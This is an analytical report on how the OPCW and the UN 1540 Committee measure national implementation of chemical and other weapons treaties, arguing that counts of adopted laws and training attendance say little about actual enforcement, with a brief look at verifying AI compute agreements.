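# Measuring treaty capacity-building by laws adopted or by laws enforced

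## What capacity-building for arms control treaties is meant to produce

Capacity-building in arms control is the training, legal drafting, equipment and advice given to a state to enable it to carry out its treaty obligations. Treaties that restrict weapons often require governments to write new crimes into their law, keep track of factories and shipments, and send accurate figures to an international body. Many governments lack the lawyers, chemists or customs officers for this work, so international organisations, other states and non-governmental groups offer to help.

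The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention from The Hague, is one of the main providers of capacity-building. VERTIC, a London-based group that specialises in treaty verification, offers governments free help with drafting their chemical weapons laws (VERTIC, *National Implementation Measures*). In a typical example of assistance, the OPCW and Malaysia ran a three-day course on declarations and inspections in Kuala Lumpur in April 2026. Abdul (2026) announced the course in *Statement by H.E. Dato’ Roseli Abdul, Permanent Representative of Malaysia*, saying that capacity-building "is where commitment to the Convention is put into practice". According to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*, regulators and people from industry worked through the procedures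 of an OPCW inspection, from reviewing declarations to coordinating on site. Counting who attended is much easier than telling whether the officials can now find a factory that is breaking the rules.

### What states have to do at home

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary commercial uses, so much of the treaty concerns civilian industry. An annex sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 lists weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest quantities, and Schedule 3 lists those it makes in bulk. Article VI (reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Article VI Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*) requires each party to adopt "the necessary measures" to keep toxic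 chemicals to permitted purposes on its territory. Each party must also declare its relevant chemicals and facilities, first within 30 days of joining and then every year, and give international inspectors access. Under Article VII, as the OPCW explains it, each party must prohibit people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids, designate a National Authority, and inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

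A National Authority is the government office that deals with the OPCW and with other parties to the Convention. The Convention does not prescribe its size or structure. The OPCW notes that one or two people inside an existing ministry may be enough in a country with little chemical industry, while a country with a large industry may need a standalone agency. The authority's main job is coordination, since customs, police and several ministries share the work, and the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) warns that it needs money, staff and knowledge to do this well. The British authority sits in the energy ministry and collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Because authorities vary so much,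 knowing that a state has one reveals very little about what the state can do.

Unlike the Convention, Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, whatever treaties that state has joined. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, meaning people and groups not acting under a state's lawful authority. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit these actors from making, acquiring, moving or using such weapons. States must also account for and protect sensitive materials, police their borders, and control exports, with penalties for violations. The resolution set up a committee to report on implementation, and the committee now records each state's measures in a table called a matrix. The resolution also invited states with the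 means to help those without. The word "effective" appears in every one of these domestic duties but is not among the three terms the resolution defines.

### The results chain

Assistance is supposed to set off a results chain, a series of steps in which each makes the next possible. Suppose, for example, that an ink factory processes five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and has told nobody. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it is on Schedule 2 because it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. A plant that processes more than one tonne of it in a year must declare this.

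| Step | What happens in the example | Do official reports usually count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Foreign lawyers help a ministry draft a bill | Yes, as courses, participants and legal reviews |
| Law | Parliament makes it an offence not to declare such a plant | Yes |
| Authority | The government names an office as its National Authority | Yes |
| Staff and powers | The office hires inspectors, who may enter plants, take samples and read records | Powers in part, as clauses in a law; staff seldom |
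| Inspections | The inspectors visit chemical plants and dealers | OPCW visits, yes; the authority's own, seldom |
| Detected violations | A dealer's sales records lead them to the ink factory | Seldom |
| Corrected violations | The factory declares its thiodiglycol and reports on time from then on | Seldom |

Almost all of the security benefit comes from the last few rows, but most of the counting covers the first few. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) covers laws and authorities, and relies on states' own reports. It shows that 166 parties had reported a law by July 2025, and 192 had an authority. National reports sometimes cover later rows, but not reliably. The British report for 2025 gives figures for declarations, licences and OPCW visits, but none for visits by the authority's own staff or for breaches they found.

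In Australia, one can follow the chain from a law to a change in behavior, at least on a small matter. The *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* created an office with a director and national inspectors. It gave the inspectors power to search declared plants, take samples, copy documents and operate equipment, with the occupier's consent or under a magistrate's warrant. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), which now does this work, describes in *Output 1.5* how it used the power. A Melbourne plant that processed a Schedule 2 chemical repeatedly sent its reports late. ASNO inspected it, and the reports have since arrived on time.

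This evidence is useful because it links an inspection to a change in behaviour, which a count of laws cannot do. But it is a single episode, described by the authority that carried out the inspection, and the breach was easy to detect because it was a late report with a known due date. A breach at the ink factory would be harder to detect because nobody expects a report from it.

The Australian inspection power would not have reached the ink factory. Under the Act as Parliament passed it, national inspectors can routinely inspect only declared facilities, meaning plants already covered by a permit or a notification. An undeclared plant has to be discovered some other way. The Act lets the director demand information from anyone who seems able to supply it, and separately allows searches where someone suspects an offence. Australia also used a survey to look for relevant facilities. ASNO's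 *Status of CWC implementation in Australia* records that the survey, running since 1995, covered more than 3,000 companies and organisations, and that around 150 of them, roughly one in twenty, had such facilities. An authority that waited for firms to come forward would depend on every firm knowing the rules and being willing to follow them.

The steps also need not happen in the order a table suggests. A customs service may seize a suspicious shipment under an old smuggling law before any chemical weapons law exists. A low number of inspections does not necessarily mean failure either, since a country with no relevant industry may have very few to carry out.

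### Formal compliance and effectiveness

A state is in formal compliance when it has the required laws and bodies, even if nobody uses them. Effectiveness is how far those laws and bodies achieve their purpose. In the example, the state reaches formal compliance when parliament has passed the law and the government has named its office. If the money then runs out and nobody hires an inspector, the state is still in formal compliance, but the ink factory operates as it did before the law.

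Formal compliance is still worth having because most enforcement depends on law. Inspectors without a legal right of entry can do little if an owner refuses to let them in, and a court cannot punish something that is not an offence. But it is a mistake to treat the existence of a law as proof that it is enforced.

Effectiveness is harder to observe, and official guidance tends to return to legal questions. The OPCW's 2019 framework advises states to review the effectiveness of their existing measures, but its examples are mostly about whether the laws meet the Convention's baseline, whether controls on toxic chemicals are adequate to the threat, whether industry has enough incentive to supply information, and whether customs officers have sufficient legal powers. These are sensible questions, but a state could answer yes to most of them without looking at any actual cases.

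The number of violations an authority detects does not show how well it enforces the law either, unless there is an independent estimate of how many exist. An authority that reports none may oversee a compliant industry or may be missing every violation. If it reports twenty, those could be nearly all the violations in the country or only a tenth of them.

Capacity-building is meant for states that would comply if they could, so it cannot fix deliberate violations. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and the OPCW verified that the declared stockpile was destroyed. But the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, reports that the OPCW was never able to confirm that the declaration was complete, and that it identified Syrian forces as the perpetrators of some later chemical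 attacks. More training for Syrian officials would not have helped, because the government was trying to deceive the inspectors.

### Two kinds of inspector

International inspectors work for the OPCW and check whether a state's declarations are true, while national inspectors work for the state and check whether companies obey its law. In Malaysia, OPCW inspectors visit plants in teams of two or three, compare each plant's activities with the annual declaration, and check that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present, according to *Verifications*, a page by the Malaysian National Authority (NACWC). NACWC's *Our Profile* lists inspecting chemical plants among the authority's own functions.

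National and OPCW inspections are easy to confuse because the two kinds of inspector often visit plants together. Under the Australian Act, an OPCW inspector enters a plant alongside a national inspector, who applies for a warrant if the operator refuses entry. A national inspector could make many such visits without ever carrying out an inspection that the national authority started itself.

Some laws provide only for international inspections. Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* gives OPCW inspectors a right of entry and lets the minister appoint officials to accompany them. It also requires firms to keep records and report, and lets officials demand information from them. But it gives Kiribati's officials no separate power to inspect a plant on their own, which may be reasonable for a small island state. A chapter headed "Inspections" in a national law may therefore cover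 only international inspections.

The OPCW's own guidance also emphasizes OPCW inspections over national ones. Its 2019 framework classes receiving OPCW inspections as an obligation and conducting national inspections as a best practice. It suggests that national visits be used to share expertise, help with declarations, ensure adequate security and prepare for the OPCW's arrival, but does not list catching violators among their purposes. The OPCW's *Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), a set of sample clauses for legislators, has a chapter on international inspections and mentions inspections of facilities by national bodies in a footnote, as a duty that a state may assign.

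This matters because international inspectors cannot do the national inspectors' work. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states by August 2025, but its routine visits go to sites that states have declared, and the ink factory is not one of them. Even if declared, the factory would not be routinely inspected, because plants handling this type of Schedule 2 chemical qualify only above ten tonnes a year. The Convention lets any party demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection anywhere in another party's territory, but as of October 2025 no party had done so. In practice, so far, the state where the undeclared plant stands has to find it.

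### AI activity

An agreement on artificial intelligence could create a similar division of labour. It would regulate the training or running of AI models on large computing facilities. To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts it repeatedly, which for the most capable models occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, often for months. Running the finished model (inference) also takes chips, and a great many if it has many users. The chips sit in data centres, buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. An agreement might limit the computation used in a single training run, or require states to register large data centres or account for advanced chips. The state where a data centre stands might struggle to check any of this. It could pass a law on training runs in a month and still have nobody able to tell whether a run was under way. From outside, a building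 that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves a permitted model to customers. The owner may be a foreign company with customers in other countries, and the few engineers who could interpret the facility's records probably work for the industry.

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement requires states to limit large training runs or to verify AI activity on their territory. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit computation or provide for data centre inspectors.

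## What the OPCW counts when it reports on national implementation

Every year the OPCW publishes an overview of how far the parties have carried out Article VII, the part of the Convention that deals with national law. The parties asked for annual reports in 2009. In 2013 they agreed on the present criteria because they considered the old ones "obsolete and ineffective". Comparable figures start in that year. The OPCW uses the results to decide which states need help and with what.

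### The seven initial measures

The initial measures are the minimum that the OPCW expects of every party, including one with no weapons to destroy or chemical plants to declare. Six of the seven are provisions that a party's law should contain, and the other is an office that the party should set up.

| Initial measure | What it requires | Parties reporting it in full, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The law uses the Convention's meanings of terms such as "chemical weapon" and "precursor" | 139 to 148, depending on the term |
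| Control of chemicals | The state controls scheduled and toxic chemicals and can report imports and exports of scheduled ones | 133 to 136, depending on the schedule |
| Prohibitions | The law forbids people and companies to do what the treaty forbids to states | 153 for chemical weapons, 140 for the rules on scheduled chemicals |
| Penalties | Breaking those prohibitions is a punishable offence | 150 for chemical weapons, 139 for the rules on scheduled chemicals |
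| Reach abroad | The offences apply to the state's citizens wherever they are | 132 |
| Power to make regulations | Ministries can issue detailed rules under the law | 142 |
| National Authority | The state has named an office to deal with the OPCW | 192 |

Of the 166 parties that had reported a law by July 2025, 130 had laws covering all the initial measures and 36 had laws covering only some. The other 27 parties had either told the OPCW that they had no law or told it nothing on the subject, and the total does not show how many did each. Somalia was the only party without a National Authority. A government can name an office without going to parliament, which helps explain why 192 parties had an authority but only 130 had complete laws.

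The total of 130 includes only states whose laws cover all the initial measures. A state that misses a single element is counted as covering "some" of them. About 150 states have reported both the ban and the penalty, so the total understates how many could prosecute somebody for making a chemical weapon. The rule also produces some odd rankings, such as placing Iceland, whose laws cover only some of the measures, below the Comoros, whose laws cover them all. This is useful to a lawyer who wants to know which clauses Iceland still has to write, but it doesn't show which country would notice a suspicious shipment sooner.

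### Additional measures for states with a chemical industry

States with plants to declare need legislation beyond this, which the OPCW records separately as additional measures. The legislation must let the government collect the information it needs for its declarations, including those on "other chemical production facilities" (plants that make chemicals outside the three schedules). It must also provide for licensing any plant that makes Schedule 1 chemicals, reporting the production of scheduled chemicals, giving inspectors access, and protecting companies' confidential information.

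By July 2025 the OPCW had classed 126 parties as having one or more of these measures. That count includes states that passed the rules but have never reported a declarable plant, while some states that do have such plants have yet to report any of the rules. The overview does not include the number of states with declarable plants, or how many of those have the full set of measures, so it is hard to tell from the count how well the law covers the world's chemical industry.

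One of the additional measures, "access to facilities and other inspection powers", requires a law that guarantees OPCW inspectors access to the relevant plants. For this measure, 118 parties had reported full provisions and 12 had reported partial ones. A companion entry (119 parties) covers whether operators and staff must support the inspectors on site. Although the first measure sounds like evidence of enforcement, a state could meet both requirements without giving its own officials any power to inspect a plant by themselves, as Kiribati's law shows.

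Even where national inspectors have the power, the entry records only that it exists. The country with the ink factory could join the 118 on the day its law took effect and still be counted ten years later, even if nobody had ever used the power.

### How an entry is made

The OPCW starts the process by sending a diplomatic note to all parties. On 17 March 2025 it asked them to update their status and fill in two tables, one for the initial measures and one for the additional ones. By the end of July, 136 had replied, the second-highest number ever. If a state did not reply, the OPCW generally left its previous entry unchanged.

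Ten of the 130 last updated their entries before 2020. Among them, Kiribati and Niue last did so in 2010, the Comoros in 2011 and Lesotho in 2012, so the information for these four is older than the criteria the OPCW uses to classify them. The old entries may still be correct, because countries seldom repeal a law of this kind, but nobody has confirmed them recently.

A law's age matters more when the treaty changes. In 2019 the parties agreed to add chemicals, including the Novichok nerve agents, to Schedule 1, the Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals. The additions took effect in June 2020. They applied automatically in countries whose law refers directly to the Convention's lists, but countries that copied the list into a statute or regulation have to amend it. By July 2025 the OPCW could confirm that the additions applied in 82 parties. Another 12 were working on it, and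 99 had either not made the change or not reported on it. At least 48 of the 130 states with supposedly complete laws had therefore not shown that those laws covered the new chemicals.

The OPCW does check some of what it receives. In the year to July 2025, its lawyers reviewed draft or existing laws from six states, provision by provision. They also have to judge how different legal systems work. Some countries put the offences into a general penal code, where a page of chemical definitions would be out of place, and some have a clause that gives treaty terms the same meaning in domestic law. In such cases the OPCW asks for an explanation and reaches what it calls "a reasonable determination". This is more sensible than applying a fixed checklist. But detailed review happens only when a state requests it, and at least seven of the 166 parties that report a law have never sent the OPCW any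 of that law's text.

Some of the errors arise because governments do not have a full picture of their own laws on the subject, as a number of them have told the OPCW. The ministry that changes a customs regulation may not tell the National Authority, and the official who filled in last year's form may have left. In 2025 several states described weaker laws than they had reported before. When the OPCW queried this, some corrected their answers, and the OPCW attributed the discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping. An online form introduced in 2020 makes such contradictions easier to spot, since staff can compare each reply with earlier ones. About 40% of the 2025 replies came through it.

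The OPCW has the least information about the states that have not reported a law. Only 9 of these 27 states answered the 2025 questionnaire, compared with about three-quarters of the others. Twenty-five of the 27 have at some point told the OPCW that they have a draft law, and each of their entries contains the words "draft legislation under development and consideration". The same words are used for the Marshall Islands, which sent three members of parliament to The Hague in July 2025 to discuss a bill close to adoption, and for The Gambia, Niger and Somalia, which had abandoned their earlier drafts and were going to start again.

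### The trend since 2013

In 2013, 107 of the 189 parties then counted (57%) had laws covering all the initial measures. By July 2025, 130 of 193 (67%) did, and the number with no reported law had fallen from 47 to 27. The gain of 23 states in twelve years is real progress, but it is slow, at about two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 would need more than 30 years.

The growth was also uneven. The total was roughly flat from 2017 to 2022, so nearly all of the rise came before or after those years. The number of states answering the questionnaire followed a similar pattern. According to the OPCW, 53 replied in 2014 and 118 in 2017. Replies rose to 130 in 2018, fell to about 105 a year from 2020 to 2022, and reached 140 in 2024. The OPCW generally leaves a state's entry unchanged if the state does not reply, so it can record few changes in a year with few replies. Some of the growth in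 the total may therefore come from states reporting laws they already had. Reporting cannot explain the whole pattern, however, because many states replied in 2018 and 2019 and the total still changed little. Parliaments may have passed few laws in those years. The totals alone are not enough to separate the effect of new legislation from that of reporting.

The OPCW's total of states with complete legislation rose from 128 to 130 between 2024 and 2025, matching the two states it names as newly complete, the Philippines and Samoa. It reclassified both after considering their latest replies and reviewing what it knew of their laws. The Philippines had sent in further legal texts during the year. The OPCW says its closer contact with Pacific states led Samoa to report that its status had changed from partial to comprehensive. A state therefore joins the total in the year the OPCW accepts that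 its law is complete, which may be well after parliament passed it.

Reclassification can also push a figure down. The clearest case is the additional measure on initial declarations, the first full account a state gives of its chemical plants after joining. In 2013 the OPCW listed 177 parties as having rules for this, although only 142 had reported any implementing law. The figure had dropped to 160 by 2024 and 159 by 2025. Eighteen countries very probably did not repeal such rules while nearly every other figure in the overview was rising. The OPCW probably became stricter about which rules it counted. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of states with full rules fell by one and the number with partial rules rose by one, which would happen if one state had been moved from full to partial.

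Even the current figure does not fit with the others. If 159 parties have full rules on initial declarations, then at least 159 have one or more additional measures, yet the OPCW's total for "one or more" is 126. The two numbers must use different rules for what qualifies, and the OPCW does not explain the difference. This matters little for deciding where to send a legal adviser, but more for anyone who would treat a rise or fall of two or three states as a sign that assistance is working or failing.

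### Russia and Syria

Russia updated its entry in 2025, and it is one of the 130 states whose laws cover all the initial measures. In March 2026 the British government accused Russia before the OPCW's Executive Council of responsibility for a death in prison caused by a toxin. The UK Government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also cited a public inquiry that held the Russian state responsible for the death of Dawn Sturgess, a British woman killed by Novichok in 2018. Russia denies involvement. The problem is that Russia's entry would be the same whoever is right.

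Syria's entry in the July 2025 overview is "No legislation", with a draft under consideration, the same wording as the entries for Jamaica and Tonga. The entry dates from 2020, so it describes the intentions of the Assad government, which fell in December 2024. It does not reflect the OPCW's doubts about Syria's weapons declaration, or the change since then in Syria's behaviour towards the Convention, which was greater than that of almost any other party. In 2025, according to the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026), the new authorities let OPCW teams visit undeclared sites and interview officials of the former regime. In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's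 *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's Director-General, told the parties in November 2026 that OPCW teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the undeclared part of the old arsenal.

Article VII is about how a state controls people and companies under its authority, and the initial measures were written as a minimum for countries that have no chemical weapons. They were not designed to detect a government's secret programme, so it is a weak criticism of the overview that it missed Russian or Syrian weapons. The OPCW has other tools for that, such as weapons declarations, inspections and investigations of alleged use.

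The reply is correct, but it limits what anyone can claim from the total. If the measures concern only the control of private persons, then "130 parties have complete legislation" does not mean "130 parties implement the Convention". Nor does the total show that those parties control private persons in practice. An official who orders a poisoning is also a person, and a law that covers all the initial measures would normally make the act a crime. But the entry does not show whether any prosecutor would enforce that law, against either a chemical dealer or a general.

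### How the OPCW judges its own assistance

The OPCW also describes much of its legal assistance in the overview. In the year to July 2025 it held joint sessions on draft laws with Namibia and with Sao Tome and Principe, and brought 23 African states together for a conference on getting their laws passed. It also paired experienced National Authorities with less experienced ones: India with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala. The OPCW says it expects these exchanges to bring "noticeable advancements" in matters such as how the authority works and handles inspections, but it does not report how anyone will check whether the advancements came.

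The OPCW usually measures training by attendance. It counted 2,765 participants in 97 capacity-building activities in 2024. Its account of 2025 for the UN Secretary-General's report on terrorism likewise lists courses for African and Pacific states on preventing illegal transfers of chemicals, a course in the Caribbean for customs officers who would then train their colleagues, and classes for customs laboratories. The stated purpose is to improve states' ability to "prevent or detect" illicit access to chemicals. The account mentions no shipments stopped by trained officers and does not compare what officers could do before and after a course.

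Adopted laws are a better measure than attendance because adoption happens outside the training itself. If the Marshall Islands passes its bill, that will be an outcome of some kind, and anyone can verify it. But it will be hard to tell how much the visit to The Hague contributed, because the OPCW invites states that are already in the final stages of adopting a law.

The OPCW began to introduce budgeting by results in 2004, and it now reports each year against key performance indicators, which are figures with a target attached. The OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025) aims to "focus on results rather than on activities", but most of its verification indicators measure the OPCW's own work. In 2024, OPCW staff processed 99.8% of industry declarations within 30 days, just above the target of 99.5%. They also completed all the paperwork on industry inspections within the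 ten days allowed, up from 85% in 2022.

This information is useful to managers. A late inspection report is a failing, and the improvement since 2022 followed the introduction of weekly tracking. But a declaration processed in 29 days may still leave out a factory.

The indicators for assistance in the same part are counts of events. The OPCW's laboratory planned five training events for member states in 2024 and held six because it added an online course. The laboratory also runs proficiency tests, in which outside laboratories analyse samples whose contents the organisers already know. The results could supply the kind of evidence that attendance figures lack, but the indicator is the number of tests the OPCW carried out (four in 2024, as planned), not how many laboratories got the right answer.

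Until recently, one verification indicator did measure the conduct of states, by counting the parties that submitted their annual declarations of past industrial activity on time. The target was 76, and 67 parties met the deadline in 2022 and 68 in 2023. The indicator was far from perfect, since the timing of a declaration does not show whether it is accurate. But it measured something that National Authorities had to do every year by a clear deadline, and it could get worse as well as better. A country with a complete law and an office that had stopped functioning would have counted towards the 130 but not the 68. The OPCW dropped the indicator from its 2024–2025 budget and gave no reason in its performance report.

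## What the 1540 Committee's matrices record

The 1540 Committee keeps a far more detailed record than the OPCW. It has a matrix for each of the 193 UN members, and in 2016 each matrix had 332 boxes for the duties in the resolution's two main paragraphs, divided by type of weapon. Most duties have one set of boxes for the law and another for enforcement. Most of what the Committee enters in the enforcement boxes is also law, so they supply less of the evidence missing from the OPCW's overview than they appear to.

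### How the Committee fills in a matrix

A small group of experts drafts each matrix and the Committee approves it. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the experts work mainly from the reports states submit about themselves. They add other official information, including what governments have told international organisations. The state then comments on the draft, and the Committee publishes the final version only if the state consents.

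Many of the boxes are marked "X", "?" or "NA", or are left blank. An "X" means that the Committee considers that the state has taken the required steps, "and/or" that the state has cited a law or "executive behaviour" as evidence. A question mark means that the references may be incomplete or not directly relevant. "NA" means that the state has declared in a binding instrument that it does not have the materials in question. The experts leave a box blank when they have too little information for an X or a question mark.

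A state may therefore have a relevant law even where its matrix has a blank. The Committee also warns more than once that an X does not mean the state has done what the resolution requires. It describes the matrices as a reference tool for arranging assistance and talking to governments, and "not a tool for measuring compliance".

### Angola's matrix

Angola is a good example because it had asked for help. The 1540 Committee compiled one matrix for it on an older version of the form, using Angola's October 2004 report and later information up to September 2013. The approval date is blank. The matrix is too old to describe Angola today, but it shows what kind of evidence goes into each column.

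| Duty | Law | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on making chemical weapons | Blank | Blank |
| Ban on using chemical weapons | Blank | "?" for a criminal-code offence of spreading toxic gases |
| Office for the Chemical Weapons Convention | Blank | Blank |
| Nuclear regulator | X for the Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority | X for the same authority |
| Border control | X for the customs code, tariffs and a customs strategy paper | X for the customs code |
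| Technical support for border control | X for legislation on red and green lanes for airport baggage | X for computerised customs clearance at Luanda's port and airport and at three regional centres |
| Control of chemical imports | X for a trade decree and ministry permits | X for a criminal-code article on bringing in chemical material without authorisation |
| Lists of goods under export control | Blank | Blank |

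The nuclear regulator's existence is enough for an X in both the law and enforcement columns. The customs code accounts for six Xs, because the experts entered it in both columns for each of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The airport baggage lanes and the computer system account for another six between them.

These entries have some value, because a computerised customs service is probably better at stopping a dangerous shipment than one that works on paper. The computer system is also the closest thing in the matrix to an action, since somebody had to buy and install it. But none of the enforcement entries refers to an inspection, a court case or a shipment that customs stopped. Without a list of controlled goods, even customs officers with good computers would have had trouble knowing which chemicals to stop.

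The last part of the matrix covers assistance. The experts noted that the United Kingdom had supported a reform of the customs administration from 2001 to 2005. They also noted that Angola wanted more help with customs procedures and training, and that the World Customs Organization had finished assessing needs there, the first phase of a programme. The new customs code and the computer system both date from around the time of the British-supported reform and may well have come out of it. However, the matrix has no space to record such a link, or whether customs officers did anything differently afterwards.

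### What counts as enforcement

The same pattern appears on the current form, in the matrix for the United States that the 1540 Committee (2020) approved in December 2020. That matrix has an X in every box for the banned activities. For making chemical weapons, the experts cited Section 229 of the federal criminal code under law, then cited it again under enforcement, along with Section 229A and a set of regulations. For keeping account of chemical production, they noted that the Department of Commerce enforces industry's compliance, but did not say how many companies it had inspected or fined.

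The current form labels this column more accurately, as "Enforcement and civil/criminal penalties". In the American entries on banned activities, it contains only statutes and regulations. An enforcement entry is thus normally a penalty that a court could impose or an agency that could act. The term "executive behaviour" in the Committee's definition of an X could also cover other evidence, such as a record of inspections, but the experts seldom seem to have had such evidence to enter.

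The 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) counted 142 states with an enforcement measure against making chemical weapons. That total is hard to read as anything but a count of states with penalties in law, because it is not believable that 142 governments had caught someone making such weapons. The Committee also uses "enforcement measures" and "penalties in place" interchangeably.

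The matrices sometimes record an enforcement measure where they record no law, although one would expect the law to come first. In 2008 the Committee found 84 states with an enforcement measure against being an accomplice to a chemical weapons offence, but only 69 with a law against it. This is probably because general criminal codes often punish accomplices to any crime, so an expert could find a penalty without finding a law about chemical weapons. Angola's matrix similarly has a question mark for penalties on the use of chemical weapons but a blank for the ban.

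### The worldwide totals

The Committee has carried out three comprehensive reviews. It began the first in 2009 and reported on it in 2010, and the other two followed in 2016 and 2022. For the 2016 review it added up the matrices of all 193 states, in which the experts had recorded 30,632 of a possible 64,076 measures, or 48%. Each measure fills one box, so a ban, a penalty and a baggage lane all count equally.

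The resolution's second paragraph requires states to ban certain activities by non-state actors, and the figures for it show how the totals vary. Each pair below gives the number of states with a law, then the number with an enforcement measure.

| Activity by non-state actors | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making them | 146 / 117 | 161 / 142 | 129 / 105 |
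| Possessing them | 135 / 122 | 151 / 141 | 116 / 103 |
| Transporting them | 110 / 104 | 106 / 106 | 97 / 95 |
| Using them | 151 / 139 | 175 / 159 | 152 / 135 |
| Financing such activities | 158 / 155 | 166 / 161 | 161 / 156 |
| Missiles and other means of delivery | 41 / 37 | 116 / 93 | 105 / 68 |

Much of this variation comes from other treaties. Chemical weapons have the highest figures in most rows because the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges its parties to pass many of the same bans. The chemical weapons figure for transport is lower because the Convention does not require a ban on transport. The figures for financing are high because many states had laws against money laundering and the funding of terrorism. Only 41 states had a law covering nuclear missiles and other delivery systems. The Committee attributes this partly to the lack of any binding nuclear or counter-terrorism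 treaty on the subject. The matrices are not independent confirmation of the OPCW's totals, because in many countries the Committee and the OPCW are counting the same statute.

States find it easier to ban things than to control them. The experts filled 66% of the boxes for banned activities. The review's totals imply about 42% for the third paragraph of the resolution, which covers accounting for and guarding materials, policing borders and controlling exports. These duties need inspectors, customs officers and licensing staff, whereas a state can enact a ban by copying text from a treaty such as the Chemical Weapons Convention into its penal code.

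The share of boxes the experts had filled varied widely by region, from 85% for the group of Western European and other states to 80% for Eastern Europe, 41% for Asia and the Pacific, 39% for Latin America and the Caribbean, and 28% for Africa. These figures do not rank the regions by danger. The Committee itself points out that the count takes no account of a state's industry or its place in international trade. The possible total of 64,076 is 332 boxes for each of 193 states, so the boxes on nuclear materials were counted even for countries that have none. An island with no chemical plants is assessed against the same list as a major chemical exporter. States can also get the same mark for very different laws. In a United Nations matrix for one Pacific island state, a single act on counter-terrorism and organised crime earns an X for the ban on making each of the three types of weapon,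 the same result as the United States gets with three separate statutes.

### Trends

The average state had 93 measures in 2008, 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016. The Committee describes the increase from 2011 to 2016 as about 7%, and Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) repeated that figure, but the increase was seven percentage points, from about 41% of the boxes to 48%. Relative to the 2011 average, it was 19%. States that started low gained about 12 points on average. Those that started high gained about 4, partly because they had fewer boxes left to fill.

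Some of the growth came from new laws, but the Committee admits that some of the newly recorded measures came from laws already in force before 2010 that the experts had missed the first time. Other measures had disappeared from the revised matrices. The number of states with a ban on transporting chemical weapons rose from 50 to 106 in five years. The review does not show how many of those 56 states had passed something new, and the OPCW's totals have the same weakness.

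Governments were also sending far fewer reports than in the early years. Of the 430 that the Committee had received by April 2016, 331 arrived between 2004 and 2008, 19 between 2009 and April 2011, and 80 over the next five years. Even then, 63 states had reported only once. The experts relied increasingly on official information from public sources, which meant they no longer depended on what a government chose to put in its report. But governments publish their laws far more readily than their inspection files, so the change is unlikely to have brought in much evidence of enforcement.

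The clearest claim about capacity-building in the 2016 review concerns Africa, where the share of filled boxes rose by ten points. The Committee notes that this "corresponded with" its closer work with African governments and the African Union. That work may have helped states pass laws, or officials who met the Committee's experts may have told them about laws that already existed. The share also rose by ten points in Eastern Europe, from a far higher starting point. The review doesn't give the date of each law or a comparison with similar states that had less contact with the Committee, and both would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

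The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) reported that the 2022 review had found "significant progress" but that full and effective implementation "remains a long-term task". The Committee had used almost the same words in 2016. It has begun updating the matrices for the next review, due by December 2027, and asked states to send new information by the end of May 2026.

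A comparison between 2016 and 2027 will need care because the Committee changed the form in 2017 and has not revised it since. The 2017 change dropped a row for stockpiling weapons and added one for attempted offences. The 2016 form had 78 boxes per state for banned activities, and the current form has 72, in 12 rows. A state's percentage could therefore go up or down even if its laws stayed the same.

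### Implementation and effectiveness

The Committee says that an X in a matrix does not show that a state has met its obligation. But it also adds up the Xs and calls the result an "implementation rate", which was 74% for the chemical weapons bans in 2016. In the same review, it calls a matrix "a good indication of a State's record of implementation".

The matrices are a reasonable way for the Committee to see where the gaps are. A row of blanks under export control is a good reason to offer a country a legal adviser, and for that purpose it does not matter much whether the Xs elsewhere stand for laws that anybody uses. But the Committee also adds up the same entries and presents the sum as progress, which is misleading because a reader will naturally take 74% to mean that the job is three-quarters done.

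The Committee does treat enforcement as the weaker area. In a briefing to UN members in June 2016, the chair of the 1540 Committee (2016) said that progress on enforcement provisions had been slower than on legal frameworks, and called these provisions "essential for effective implementation". The chair was still describing provisions, however, rather than actual enforcement. For chemical weapons, the review's enforcement figures for the twelve activities add up to about 90% of its figures for laws, so the gap is small. It would probably be much larger if the enforcement column recorded inspections or prosecutions.

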